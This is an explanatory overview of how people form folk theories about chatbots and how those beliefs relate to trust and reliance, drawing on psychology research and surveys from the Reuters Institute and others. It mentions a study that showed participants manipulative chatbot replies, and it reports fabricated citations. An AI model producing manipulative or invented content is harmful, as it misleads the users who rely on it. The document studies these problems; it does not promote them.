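# Why people expect machines to be truthful, and how that shapes their reliance on AI

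## What is a folk theory, and when is trust in a machine warranted?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. People ask them about symptoms, contracts, history and the news, and the replies are fluent and orderly whether or not they are correct. Readers have to decide how far to believe them. Few users know how a chatbot works, so most rely on an informal idea of it: that it looks up the facts, that a machine has no reason to lie, that it has read everything, or that it says what its company wants people to hear.

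Researchers in communication, psychology and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) collect these ideas and test their effects. The practical worry is uncritical reliance, which means accepting an answer without any check that would have caught an error. But a person who rejects every answer from a usually reliable source will also be wrong more often than necessary. To work out which beliefs lead to which failure, researchers need fairly exact terms for the belief, the attitude that may follow from it, and the behaviour.

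### Folk theories, mental models and heuristics

A folk theory is an informal explanation that people use to make sense of how something works and to decide how to act towards it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the education of the person who gives it. Researchers and policymakers also hold folk theories, often alongside a technical account of the same system. Folk theories about machines tend to go wrong by taking something true too far. Lin's examples are slogans that originally had a narrower use. "Stochastic parrots", the idea that chatbots stitch words together without reference to meaning, was one part of a wider critique of the scale of these systems and the origins of their data. It became a folk theory when people separated it from that critique and used it as a complete account of what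 the systems are.

A mental model is narrower than a folk theory. It is a person's working picture of a particular system, used to predict what the system will do next. A user who expects a chatbot to have forgotten yesterday's conversation is using a mental model. A folk theory can contain a mental model, but it also covers why the system behaves as it does, including whose interests it serves, and people share it in conversation and in the press. A heuristic is a rule that links a cue to a judgment, such as "a long answer is a careful answer", without any explanation. The machine heuristic is one such rule, and its cue is that the source is a machine.

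The boundaries are unclear in practice. Someone who judged an answer by a shortcut can usually offer a theory when an interviewer asks why, but that theory may have played no part in the judgement. Interviews are therefore good evidence of which explanations people can offer, but weaker evidence of which ones guide their judgements.

Psychologists also use a related term, "Theory of Machine", modelled on "theory of mind", for beliefs about how intelligent systems work, what information they use and what they can do. According to *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, such beliefs can be technically wrong and still shape behaviour. In the researchers' experiments, people made numerical estimates with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with a verbal explanation or when they could ask for one, and less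 weight when the explanation hinted that the advice was poor. This is evidence that people respond to conversational cues. That the cues changed their beliefs is an inference, because the experiments measured only how much people used the advice.

### Why a listener needs a theory of the speaker

People form theories about chatbots partly because they form them about every speaker. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, start from a conflict of interest. Listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to produce some effect in the listener, and a falsehood sometimes does that better than the truth. Without a defence, listeners would lose more than they gained from listening, and they would stop. Since people do keep listening, Sperber and colleagues infer that humans have mental mechanisms for filtering what others tell them, a process they call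 epistemic vigilance.

Listeners judge a claim partly by its content, such as whether it contradicts what they already know, and partly by its source. A reliable informant must be competent, which means having genuine information, and benevolent, which means intending to share it. An informant who is indifferent to the truth fails the second condition, as does a malicious one. Both conditions vary with the topic and the occasion. Joan, for example, may be an excellent guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who are well-meaning and accurate, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information.

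A listener can't see a speaker's competence or honesty, and has to infer them from some idea of who is speaking and why. Doing this afresh for each topic takes effort, and people often settle for a general impression. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants judged the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second. Those ratings correlated at .73 with ratings made without a time limit.

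Researchers disagree about how much of this filtering happens by default. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued that people first accept what they hear and examine it afterwards, if at all. In their experiment, participants read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care about those statements, and that the effect disappeared in a later experiment where a statement's falsity affected the listener's impression of someone. They see vigilance as compatible with trust, though opposed to blind trust, and compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide because everyone stays somewhat alert. The dispute suggests a testable prediction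 about chatbots, that people will check answers least where an error seems to matter least.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot is built around a large language model. As Lin describes it, the model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions fit the text better. The weights end up as a compressed, lossy record of patterns in that text rather than a table of stored answers, though the model can reproduce some passages word for word. To write a reply, the software picks a next token using the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. Because the picking can involve chance, the same question may get different replies, even though the weights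 stay fixed. Prediction alone doesn't involve looking anything up or checking a sentence against the world, but the model often produces true sentences because so many of the patterns in human writing follow the facts.

Most products use a model that has had further training. In instruction tuning, developers train it on examples of good responses to requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which outputs they prefer, and developers use those preferences to shift the weights towards replies that raters find helpful, harmless or honest. Both methods change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a filter to an unchanged model. The company then adds its own instructions, the system prompt, to the text that the model continues, and it may also add filters and tools. One common tool is web search, in which software fetches pages and inserts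 them into the text before the model predicts a reply. Lin cites a test in which retrieved material raised the factual accuracy of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent. But the reply is still a prediction, and it can misreport the page it draws on.

This way of producing text makes vigilance towards the source harder. A human speaker who sounds confident has a reputation to lose and interests that a listener can weigh. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that training on preferences produces the manner of a trustworthy speaker without those stakes. Readers then infer a persona from register and fluency, and judge that instead. Citations are of limited help, because an invented reference looks just like a real one. Kubsch reports that, in one check of research proposals that a leading model drafted without access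 to the literature, 44.5 per cent of the references were fabricated.

Kubsch also answers the psychologist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, who holds that people are hard to deceive. Kubsch says that may be true with human speakers, who have something to lose by giving false cues, but not with a machine trained to produce the same cues with nothing to lose. The argument is theoretical, and it somewhat understates what users have to go on. A chatbot's maker has a reputation and commercial interests, and courts can hold the company that deploys it to account, as a tribunal did when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer. A regular user can also learn over time where a given product fails, though there is still no speaker with something at stake in each particular sentence.

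### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a source will be right and candid, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on or adopting what the source says. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, divide trust into performance trust (that the system works) and moral trust (that it is sincere and follows ethical norms). These are similar to Sperber and colleagues' competence and benevolence.

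Some philosophers object that nobody can trust a machine, because trust in their sense requires a partner capable of goodwill or of honouring a commitment. On this view, a person can only rely on a chatbot, as one relies on a chair. Everett and colleagues set this objection aside without refuting it. Whatever trust ought to mean, people treat these systems as things they can trust, which is enough for a study of what people believe. Participants in one study found "I trust the AI" a natural thing to say and "I trust the moon" an odd one.

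How much people trust an adviser often doesn't match how much they rely on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also notes earlier findings that people accept advice from systems they have reservations about.

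*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' answers to a questionnaire about trusting and believing the system correlated with how often they followed its recommendations at r = .425, so stated attitudes accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. A survey in which most people express distrust of AI is therefore poor evidence that they ignore its advice.

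### Trust that follows reliability

More trust is an improvement only if the source deserves it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) gives the most useful account of when it does. The paper defines trust as believing that an AI system can keep a particular "contract" and accepting being vulnerable if it does not. The contract is whatever the person expects of the system, such as correct dosages or fair treatment of applicants. Someone can trust a chatbot to keep one contract and not another, so "Do you trust AI?" is a badly formed question. Because trust requires vulnerability, a participant who already knows the answer, or loses nothing if the system is wrong, is not trusting it, and an experiment built on trivial tasks does not measure trust.

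On this account, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, we can imagine changing how well the system can keep the contract and ask whether the person's trust would change as a result. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. A large budget tends to buy both a handsome design and an accurate model, so a user who trusts a product because it looks good will often be right. But that user's trust would stay the same if somebody put a worse model behind the same screen, so it was unwarranted even while the answers were good. Researchers can turn this test into an experiment by measuring trust, secretly making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again. The amount of change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

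Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. It is intrinsic if the user can follow the system's actual reasoning and finds it sound, as a patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. It is extrinsic if it comes from results, such as a long record of correct diagnoses or the opinion of an expert who has tested the system, so it doesn't require the user to understand how the system works. Distrust can be warranted in the same sense, and it is desirable when a system cannot keep a contract.

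The same test applies to folk theories. "A machine has no motive to lie" is equally true of accurate and inaccurate chatbots, so someone who trusts a chatbot for this reason alone would keep trusting it however inaccurate it became. "It looks things up" is a better basis for trust, provided the user notices when the chatbot hasn't searched and trusts that reply less.

Jacovi and colleagues say their definition of warranted trust does not apply when people trust a system because they trust its developer, which they treat as indirect trust between people. This leaves a gap, because the developer chooses the training and the system prompt, and much of a user's expectation of candour is about the company. Under a slightly wider definition that covers this case, trust is warranted when it is caused by, and varies with, how reliable the source is on the matter at hand, whether a failure would come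 from ignorance or from someone's interest.

### Measuring reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of behaviour. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. The researchers discard cases in which the person's first answer matched the AI's, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the advice or on their own judgement. The two measures are ratios calculated from the remaining cases.

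- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Relative AI reliance falls below 1 when people reject right answers from the AI (underreliance), and relative self-reliance falls below 1 when they adopt wrong ones (overreliance).

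Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them and the person on 30. The person switches to the AI's answer on 63 of the 70 and 27 of the 30. Relative AI reliance is 63/70, or 0.9. Relative self-reliance is 3/30, or 0.1, because the person kept their own answer on only 3 of the 30 questions they had right. The person ends with 63 + 3 = 66 right answers, four fewer than if they had switched every time. The table compares this user with three others.

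| User | Switches when the AI is right (of 70) | Switches when the AI is wrong (of 30) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Switches 90 times, blindly | 63 | 27 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 66 |
| Always switches | 70 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 70 |
| Switches 90 times, as well as possible | 70 | 20 | 1 | 0.33 | 80 |

The user with 66 right answers accepts nine in ten of the AI's answers, whether they are right or wrong. This user's discernment, the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, is zero. Schoeffer and colleagues give a formula for someone who cannot tell good advice from bad. If the AI is right with probability p and the person accepts its advice with probability a, the expected share of right answers is ap + (1 − a)(1 − p), which here is 0.63 + 0.03. As long as p is above one half,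 such a person does best by accepting everything. A user needs discernment to get more right than the AI's own 70, and the user in the last row of the table gets 80 right with the same number of switches.

A person's trust can be warranted even when their discernment is zero. The user in the example may have learned over months that this AI is usually right, and would switch less if it got worse. That trust passes the test of Jacovi and colleagues, even though the user cannot pick out a single error.

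In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. Without explanations, participants accepted right advice about 30 per cent of the time (relative AI reliance) and rejected wrong advice about 72 per cent of the time (relative self-reliance). Schemmer and colleagues read the second figure as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong, but it looks more like a general reluctance to switch, because participants accepted wrong advice (28 per cent) almost as often as right advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, participants accepted right advice 39 per cent of the time and wrong advice 31 per cent of the time, a modest gain in discernment. The rise in relative AI reliance was only just significant. Average trust on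 a seven-point scale was almost the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40), so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the change.

The measures are in common use, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of the field, finds limited research on consensus and validity across domains. For chatbots, the main difficulty is that the measures need the person's own answer before they see the AI's. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that many real decisions involve no such answer, and that people who commit to a first answer may cling to it. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug has no first answer. Relative self-reliance is then undefined, and researchers should instead measure how often the person adopts right and wrong answers, and whether they checked them.

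## What do surveys show people believe about AI and the companies behind it?

Opinion surveys can show how common a belief is if the sample resembles the public and the question is clear. In surveys about chatbots, the sample is often unrepresentative and the question often unclear. Estimates of how many people trust chatbots run from about one in five to about two in three, and much of that gap arises because researchers asked different groups different questions. Surveys cannot measure reliance, because respondents describe their attitudes and habits without a particular AI answer in front of them.

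### How people think a chatbot works

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults multiple-choice questions about AI. They weighted the sample to match the national population and reported a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. The institute mainly analyzed attitudes, but it released the full dataset, which Mishra (2026) used in *How do people think AI works?* to assess how much people understood about AI.

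| Question | Accurate answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text (86%) | Play video games (5%), control robots (5%), manage spreadsheets (4%) |
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (39%) | Programmers wrote rules (33%), people typed in answers to millions of questions (23%) |
| What is it doing when it responds? | Guessing which words come next, from learned patterns (28%) | Looking up the exact answer in a database (45%), following a script of prewritten responses (21%), passing on what a human writes (6%) |
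| What does "hallucination" mean? | The AI makes things up (51%) | It creates images in its mind (21%), it gets overwhelmed by too many questions (18%) |

Most people know what a chatbot is for, but far fewer know how it produces a reply. The four answers to the third question add up to 100 per cent, leaving no room for "don't know", so some respondents were probably guessing. Random guessing would give each answer 25 per cent. The 28 per cent who chose word prediction are barely above that level, while the 45 per cent who chose the database are well above it. This is good evidence that Americans find the database idea plausible, but weaker evidence of how many had that idea before a pollster suggested it.

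The wording may also have pushed people away from the accurate option. "Guessing" sounds dismissive of a product that is often right, and a respondent who had watched a chatbot search the web might have picked "looking up" as the nearest description. That respondent would still be wrong about the "exact answer", because the chatbot produces its reply by prediction even when it searches.

Regular users did no better than anyone else, with 27 per cent choosing word prediction and 44 per cent the database. If regular users are the roughly 30 per cent of the sample who used chatbots at least sometimes, they number about 690, and their margin of error of nearly six points is too large to distinguish them from the public at large. Frequent users and college graduates did better on how AI learns to write. One possible reason is that the training of these systems is widely discussed, whereas predicted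 and retrieved answers look the same on the screen.

The wrong options in the last question show that it tested whether people knew the jargon term "hallucination". Someone who has caught a chatbot in several errors may never have met the word, so Mishra goes too far in concluding that half the public does not know that AI can make things up. The figures for users and non-users were again close, at 49 and 52 per cent.

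Mishra also suspects that people who think the answers come from a database of verified facts will trust them more than they should. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the analysis does not compare how much people with and without this belief trust the answers.

### How much people trust the answers

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveys news audiences around the world each year for its Digital News Report. The 2026 edition's chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, covers standalone products such as ChatGPT and Gemini but not the AI summaries that appear above search results. Across all markets, 20 per cent of people said they trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37 per cent who said they trust most news most of the time. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that 32 per cent in the same survey said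 they trust news from search engines.

Among chatbot users, 44 per cent trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. Ten per cent of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. If the 44 per cent figure refers to this group, trust across all respondents should be 0.10 × 44 + 0.90 × 17, or 19.7 per cent, which matches the published 20. More than three-quarters of that total comes from people who trust chatbot news but had not used it that week, so the overall figure mostly reflects chatbots' reputation.

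The Reuters Institute takes the 44 per cent as a sign that users think chatbots perform reasonably well. It also found that people use chatbots for news more in countries where trust in chatbot news is higher, and that this link between trust and use is considerably stronger than for social media. Its explanation is that people often come across news on social media by accident but have to choose to get it from a chatbot, which they are less likely to do if they distrust it.

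These two readings imply different things about whether the trust is warranted. Trust is at least partly a response to the chatbot's record if sceptical people come to trust it after months of good answers, but not if people started using chatbots because they already trusted them. It may also be that people who get bad answers stop using chatbots and are no longer counted as users. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Nobody checked the answers that respondents had received either, so the 44 per cent could be too high or too low for how accurate the products are.

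The share of people who count as AI users also depends on what a survey asks. The Reuters Institute runs a separate survey on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covered Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, and its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway. In the later survey, 38 per cent had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24 per cent in 2025, according to *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Some of that rise could come from the three added countries, unless the comparison leaves them out. The 38 per cent figure is nearly four times the share who use chatbots for news in the Digital News Report, so many people who ask a chatbot about recipes or a rash would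 not count as users in a survey about news.

People who say they don't use AI may still read several AI answers in a day. The Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that 65 per cent of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes, including 45 per cent who see them often or extremely often. Another 13 per cent were unsure how often they saw them. AI text can also go unnoticed on news sites. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that only 24 per cent of respondents in the nine-country survey recalled seeing a label on AI-made content in the past week.

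### Why UK surveys seem to contradict each other

The UK has the lowest use of chatbots for news of any country in the Digital News Report, at 4 per cent. Since trust and use go together across countries, UK trust in chatbot news is probably well below the 20 per cent average. Yet Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that clear majorities trust chatbots on most of the topics covered. They surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and asked how far people trusted the accuracy of information from six kinds of source, including chatbots. The share who trusted chatbots at least somewhat was 63 per cent for elections, 67 for health, 69 for legal matters, 70 for climate change and 71 for public services. It fell below half only for advice on personal relationships, at 38 per cent.

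| | Digital News Report 2026 | Enock and Margetts |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Adults in more than 40 markets | UK adults from an online panel |
| What they rated | News from AI chatbots | Information from AI chatbots on a named topic |
| Weekly users in the sample | 10% for news (4% in the UK) | About 68% for any purpose |
| Share expressing trust | 20% | 63–71% on five of the six topics |
| Share with strong trust | Not separated | 16–24% on the same topics |

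One cause of the gap is the sample. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website whose members volunteer for online studies. They matched the sample to the UK population on age, gender and region, but that does not make it typical in its use of technology. In this sample, 92.7 per cent had used a chatbot. A 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, which Enock and Margetts cite, found that 58 per cent of the UK public had used one and 35 per cent used one every week. Enock and Margetts say their figures for use are unlikely to hold for the whole country.

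The sample matters because regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust. The odds of trusting chatbots were 3.27 to 4.54 times as high among regular users. Enock and Margetts describe these users as that many times more likely to trust chatbots, which exaggerates the difference because trust is common. For health information, the odds ratio is 3.64. With 68 per cent of the sample using chatbots weekly and 67 per cent trusting them overall, that corresponds to trust among roughly 76 per cent of regular users and 47 per cent of the rest, which makes regular users about 1.6 times as likely to trust them.

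These estimates also allow a rough correction for weekly use. If only 35 per cent of people were weekly users, as in the Ipsos study, overall trust in health information would be 0.35 × 76 + 0.65 × 47, or about 57 per cent. That is only about ten points below the uncorrected figure and still a majority. The true figure is probably lower, because the infrequent users in the Prolific sample had mostly tried a chatbot and many people in the wider public have not.

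The answer scale explains more of the difference between these results. Respondents chose between "not at all", "not very much", "somewhat" and "very much", with no neutral option, so a person with no firm view had to lean one way. Anyone who picked "somewhat" was counted as trusting. Only 18 per cent trusted chatbots "very much" on health, and 16 per cent on elections. Someone who trusts a chatbot somewhat on legal matters might well decline to say that they trust its news, without contradicting themselves.

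The questions also differ in subject. "News from AI chatbots" brings to mind recent and disputed events, which most British people have never asked a chatbot about. Information on public services may mean bin collections and passport forms. Because so few people use chatbots for news, a UK average almost entirely reflects the opinions of non-users. If 44 per cent of the 4 per cent who use chatbots for news trusted the results, they would add less than two points to the national figure, which could still be as low as 6 per cent.

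Differences in sample, scale and subject can explain why one survey finds a small minority and another a large majority, so the exact percentage is of limited use without the question. The two studies disagree even on comparisons within a survey, which should be more reliable because every source is rated on the same scale. In the Digital News Report, people trust chatbot news less than news in general. Enock and Margetts found more trust in chatbots than in newspapers and television on every topic. The answer scale cannot explain this difference. More likely causes are the digitally confident sample (89 per cent rated their own digital skills as good or very good) and the difference between asking about news and asking about subjects such as health.

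Respondents in both studies trusted chatbots less than online search, and Enock and Margetts found that people also trusted chatbots less than experts on every topic. The drop in trust on personal relationships suggests that people do not trust machines equally on every subject. But across the five more factual subjects, trust varied by only eight points. A survey of trust cannot show whether chatbots are about equally accurate on elections, law and health.

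### How many people click through to the sources

The Digital News Report also asked people how often they click through from a chatbot's answer to the original news source, but accounts of the result differ. According to GIJN, 42 per cent of chatbot users always or often do. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives a figure of 4 per cent who regularly click through. It puts this figure beside the trust of "active users", which leaves the impression that the 4 per cent is a share of chatbot users.

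The Reuters Institute's figure of 4 per cent and GIJN's figure of 42 per cent are both right, but they are percentages of different groups. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked the question, 4 per cent of all respondents, including the large majority who never use chatbots for news, said they always or often click through to the sources. Only 9 per cent of respondents in those markets used chatbots for news. Four out of nine is 44 per cent, and because both numbers are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 37 to 53 per cent, which is consistent with GIJN's figure. So about four in ten people who get news from chatbots say they always or often open the sources.

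The same confusion affects comparisons with other platforms. Nineteen per cent of all respondents said they regularly click through from search engines and 17 per cent from social media, but far more people get news in those ways than from chatbots. Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the report, says in an episode of the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that the figure for chatbots is low mostly because few people use them for news. It does not show that chatbot users are less careful than search engine users.

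National figures also have to be converted from shares of all respondents to shares of chatbot users. In South Korea, 14 per cent of respondents use chatbots for news and 8 per cent regularly click through to the sources, which suggests that more than half of users do so. In the UK, the figures are 4 and 1 per cent, which suggests about a quarter of users, but the numbers are so small that rounding alone allows anything from 11 to 43 per cent.

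People's reasons for clicking are more informative about trust. Among those who click through from chatbots, 51 per cent do so for more detail, compared with 59 per cent for search and 60 per cent for social media. Chatbot users were more likely than search or social media users to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about its source. The Reuters Institute suggests that more of the clicks from chatbots are motivated by doubt or curiosity about accuracy. At least some users who trust chatbots enough to ask them about the news therefore still want to confirm the answer.

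Even so, clicking is a rough measure of checking. Readers can open a link without comparing it with the answer, or catch an error from memory or by asking elsewhere without clicking. The figures are also self-reported. People forget what they did and tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, which would make four in ten an overestimate, although the institute notes that self-reports can err in either direction. Chatbot use for news is also more common among the most intensive news consumers (18 per cent) than among those who look at the news once a day (7 per cent), so the habits of people who use chatbots for news may be a poor guide to what people do after asking a chatbot about a medicine or a tenancy agreement.

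### Worry, intentions and the companies

Many people who use AI are wary of it. In the study by Enock and Margetts, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70 per cent that they felt worried about the risks, so at least 47 per cent felt both. More than half of the 68 per cent who use chatbots weekly must have been worried, because everyone else could account for at most 32 of the 70 percentage points.

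The nine-country survey shows a similar pattern. According to Abu-Fadel, 12 per cent of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, while 38 per cent had used generative AI for information in the past week, so at least 26 per cent had used it without being comfortable with AI-made news. These answers do not conflict, because a person can want reporters to write the news and still ask a chatbot to explain it.

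Doubts about accuracy are only part of this wariness. In a March 2026 poll of Americans, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if the AI tool had proved more accurate. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, takes this as a sign of the lack of trust that runs through the poll. Respondents may instead have thought that a human and an AI together would catch more than either alone. But if they accepted that the AI was more accurate, stronger evidence of accuracy would not by itself have satisfied them. They may have wanted someone who could be held responsible or who cared about the patient, which is closer to moral trust than to performance trust. The same poll found that 70 per cent expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, which is a reason to dislike the technology whether or not its answers are true.

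In September 2025 the polling company Verasight came closer to the question of motive when it asked 353 US adults how far they believed that their main AI assistant "has intentions". *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports that 47 per cent thought it probably or definitely does not, 37 per cent thought it probably or definitely does, and 16 per cent were unsure. Each share has a margin of error of 6.8 points, so the ten-point lead could be due to chance. The survey shows that Americans are divided over whether their assistant is just a tool or has purposes of its own.

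The question about the machine's intentions does not show whether the 47 per cent believe that a machine has no motive to lie. An assistant with intentions might have good ones. People who say that it has none may still think that the company behind it does, and that its answers serve the company's interests. The question does not distinguish them from people who think that nobody's interests are involved.

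What people ask chatbots to do also gives indirect evidence of whether they see them as neutral. The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, which have low scores for press freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. The institute remarks that audiences may be sceptical when publishers make such assessments, because publishers have vested interests. People may turn to a chatbot instead because they think it has less at stake, or just because it is quick, which 39 per cent of users give as a reason for using chatbots for news. The companies that make chatbots also have vested interests, in advertising, regulation and their dealings with publishers, but the survey does not show whether users take these into account.

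In the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025), 44 per cent of the US public expected AI to increase misinformation and a third expected it to reduce it. Nearly half preferred AI that solves technical problems efficiently to AI that mimics human conversation and empathy. The tracker presents this preference as a win for machine-like AI "on trust", but it is not a measure of trust, since people could prefer an efficient tool because they find simulated empathy tiresome.

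None of these questions mentions a company. Worry about AI's risks can include distrust of its makers, but it can equally be about job losses or other people using chatbots to spread lies. Enock and Margetts did not ask about developers, and they list public expectations of technology companies as a subject for further research. Their respondents could have trusted a chatbot on climate change while thinking poorly of the firm that sells it. These attitudes are compatible because a company has no reason to mislead people about facts in which it has no stake, such as the boiling point of water.

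Distrust of a company should therefore matter most where the company has something to gain. A survey could test this by asking people how much they would trust a chatbot on its maker's safety record, a rival's products, a proposed AI law and, for comparison, a subject such as medieval history. People who think the chatbot speaks for its company should trust it much less on the first three topics than on history. People who think it has no interests should rate all four about the same, apart from differences in how much they think it knows about each. A general question about trust in "AI" or "AI companies" would not reveal this difference.

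## Why do people think a machine would tell the truth?

Surveys can show how many people think a chatbot uses a database, but not how they reason from that belief to trusting its answers. Interviews and focus groups can show this reasoning, though they involve too few people to show how common it is. Interviewees seldom state their full argument. They give a conclusion and perhaps one premise, and the analyst has to supply the rest.

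People give six arguments for trusting a chatbot. Three are about competence: it looks things up, it calculates, and it has read everything. The other three are about honesty: it has no motive to lie, it is on the user's side, and its makers or the law would not let it say false things. Distrustful users make arguments about the company, politics and the machine's indifference to truth, and these can be just as faulty.

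### How people build these theories

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed how chatbots work. Participants had theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, its characteristics and what users can expect of it. They formed these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", trying a chatbot and drawing conclusions from what happened, and comparing it to familiar objects.

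Technical terms carry their everyday meanings. Someone who hears that a machine "learns" may expect it to learn from a correction, as a pupil does, although a chatbot's weights stay fixed while people use it. People can also mislead themselves with the words they choose. *Where Information Comes From* reports on interviews that CNTI, a research centre for news and technology, held with weekly chatbot users in the United States and India. The interviewees had no clear vocabulary for how a chatbot produces text, so they used words such as "thinking" and "reading". Some meant these only as shorthand, but others went on to assume that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, and that its answer must therefore reflect them.

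Most people can now also draw on their own experience with AI. Nearly all the Australian adults in a study by Lupton and Bailey-Charteris (2026), *‘You can’t put the cat back in the bag once it’s out’*, had experimented with generative AI. Sometimes that experience rightly makes people doubt what a chatbot tells them. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 young adults pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, and asked whether anything in them felt manipulative or deceptive. One participant was quick to suspect a list of academic references because ChatGPT had often given her links that did not match its claims.

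But people learn only some of a chatbot's weaknesses from using it. Well over half of CNTI's interviewees said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot, yet few could describe an instance. They gently corrected the chatbot and kept using it, and were more patient with it than with the news media. They also tended to catch errors on subjects they already knew, where they needed the chatbot's help least. One noticed that a chatbot had supplied last year's football schedule, an error that someone new to the sport might have missed.

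When people compare a chatbot to something familiar, they assume the two share more than the likeness that prompted the comparison. A chatbot resembles a library in that both contain a great deal of information, so people can easily assume that the chatbot's contents are also still as their authors wrote them. People also compare chatbots to humans. In-Mind describes a general human tendency to reason socially about AI, and the same user can think of a chatbot as a reference book when asking about tax and as a confidant when asking about a marriage.

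### "It looks up stored facts"

Some people believe that a chatbot finds facts that people have recorded somewhere reliable and passes them on, so its answer is as good as the record. One Indian interviewee told CNTI that chatbots are "nothing but a library" that picks up information humans have stored. Others thought chatbots collect data from "sources like Google and YouTube". Nearly half of the Americans in the survey that Mishra analysed chose a version of this explanation.

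The argument fails because a model working from its weights has no record to find and pass on, so it composes an answer instead. Unlike a library, it can therefore supply a source that doesn't exist. The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog about academic publishing, described an early case in which ChatGPT cited a study, attributed to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, on whether tweets about research papers go with more citations. The writer looked for the study and contacted a news editor at the association's journal, *Science*, who had never heard of it. When asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised and replied that it could find no such study.

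People who think of a chatbot as a library will watch for the faults that libraries have. CNTI's interviewees worried a good deal about old or partial information. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, which combined a survey of 220 people with 12 interviews, people who reported misleading output from ChatGPT most often said it was over-simplified or out of date. These faults may not be the most common, because respondents could report only what they had noticed. They could recognize an old fact by its date, but nothing on the screen would show them that a fact was invented.

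When a chatbot searches the web, the theory is closer to the truth, since the software does fetch real pages, but its reply may not match them. Most of CNTI's interviewees assumed that it did. They judged the answer by the names of the linked sites, and one American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". That would be sensible with a human author, who risks embarrassment by citing a source that says something else. But a chatbot can attach links to a garbled summary just as it can to an accurate one, so the links are useful evidence only to a reader who opens them.

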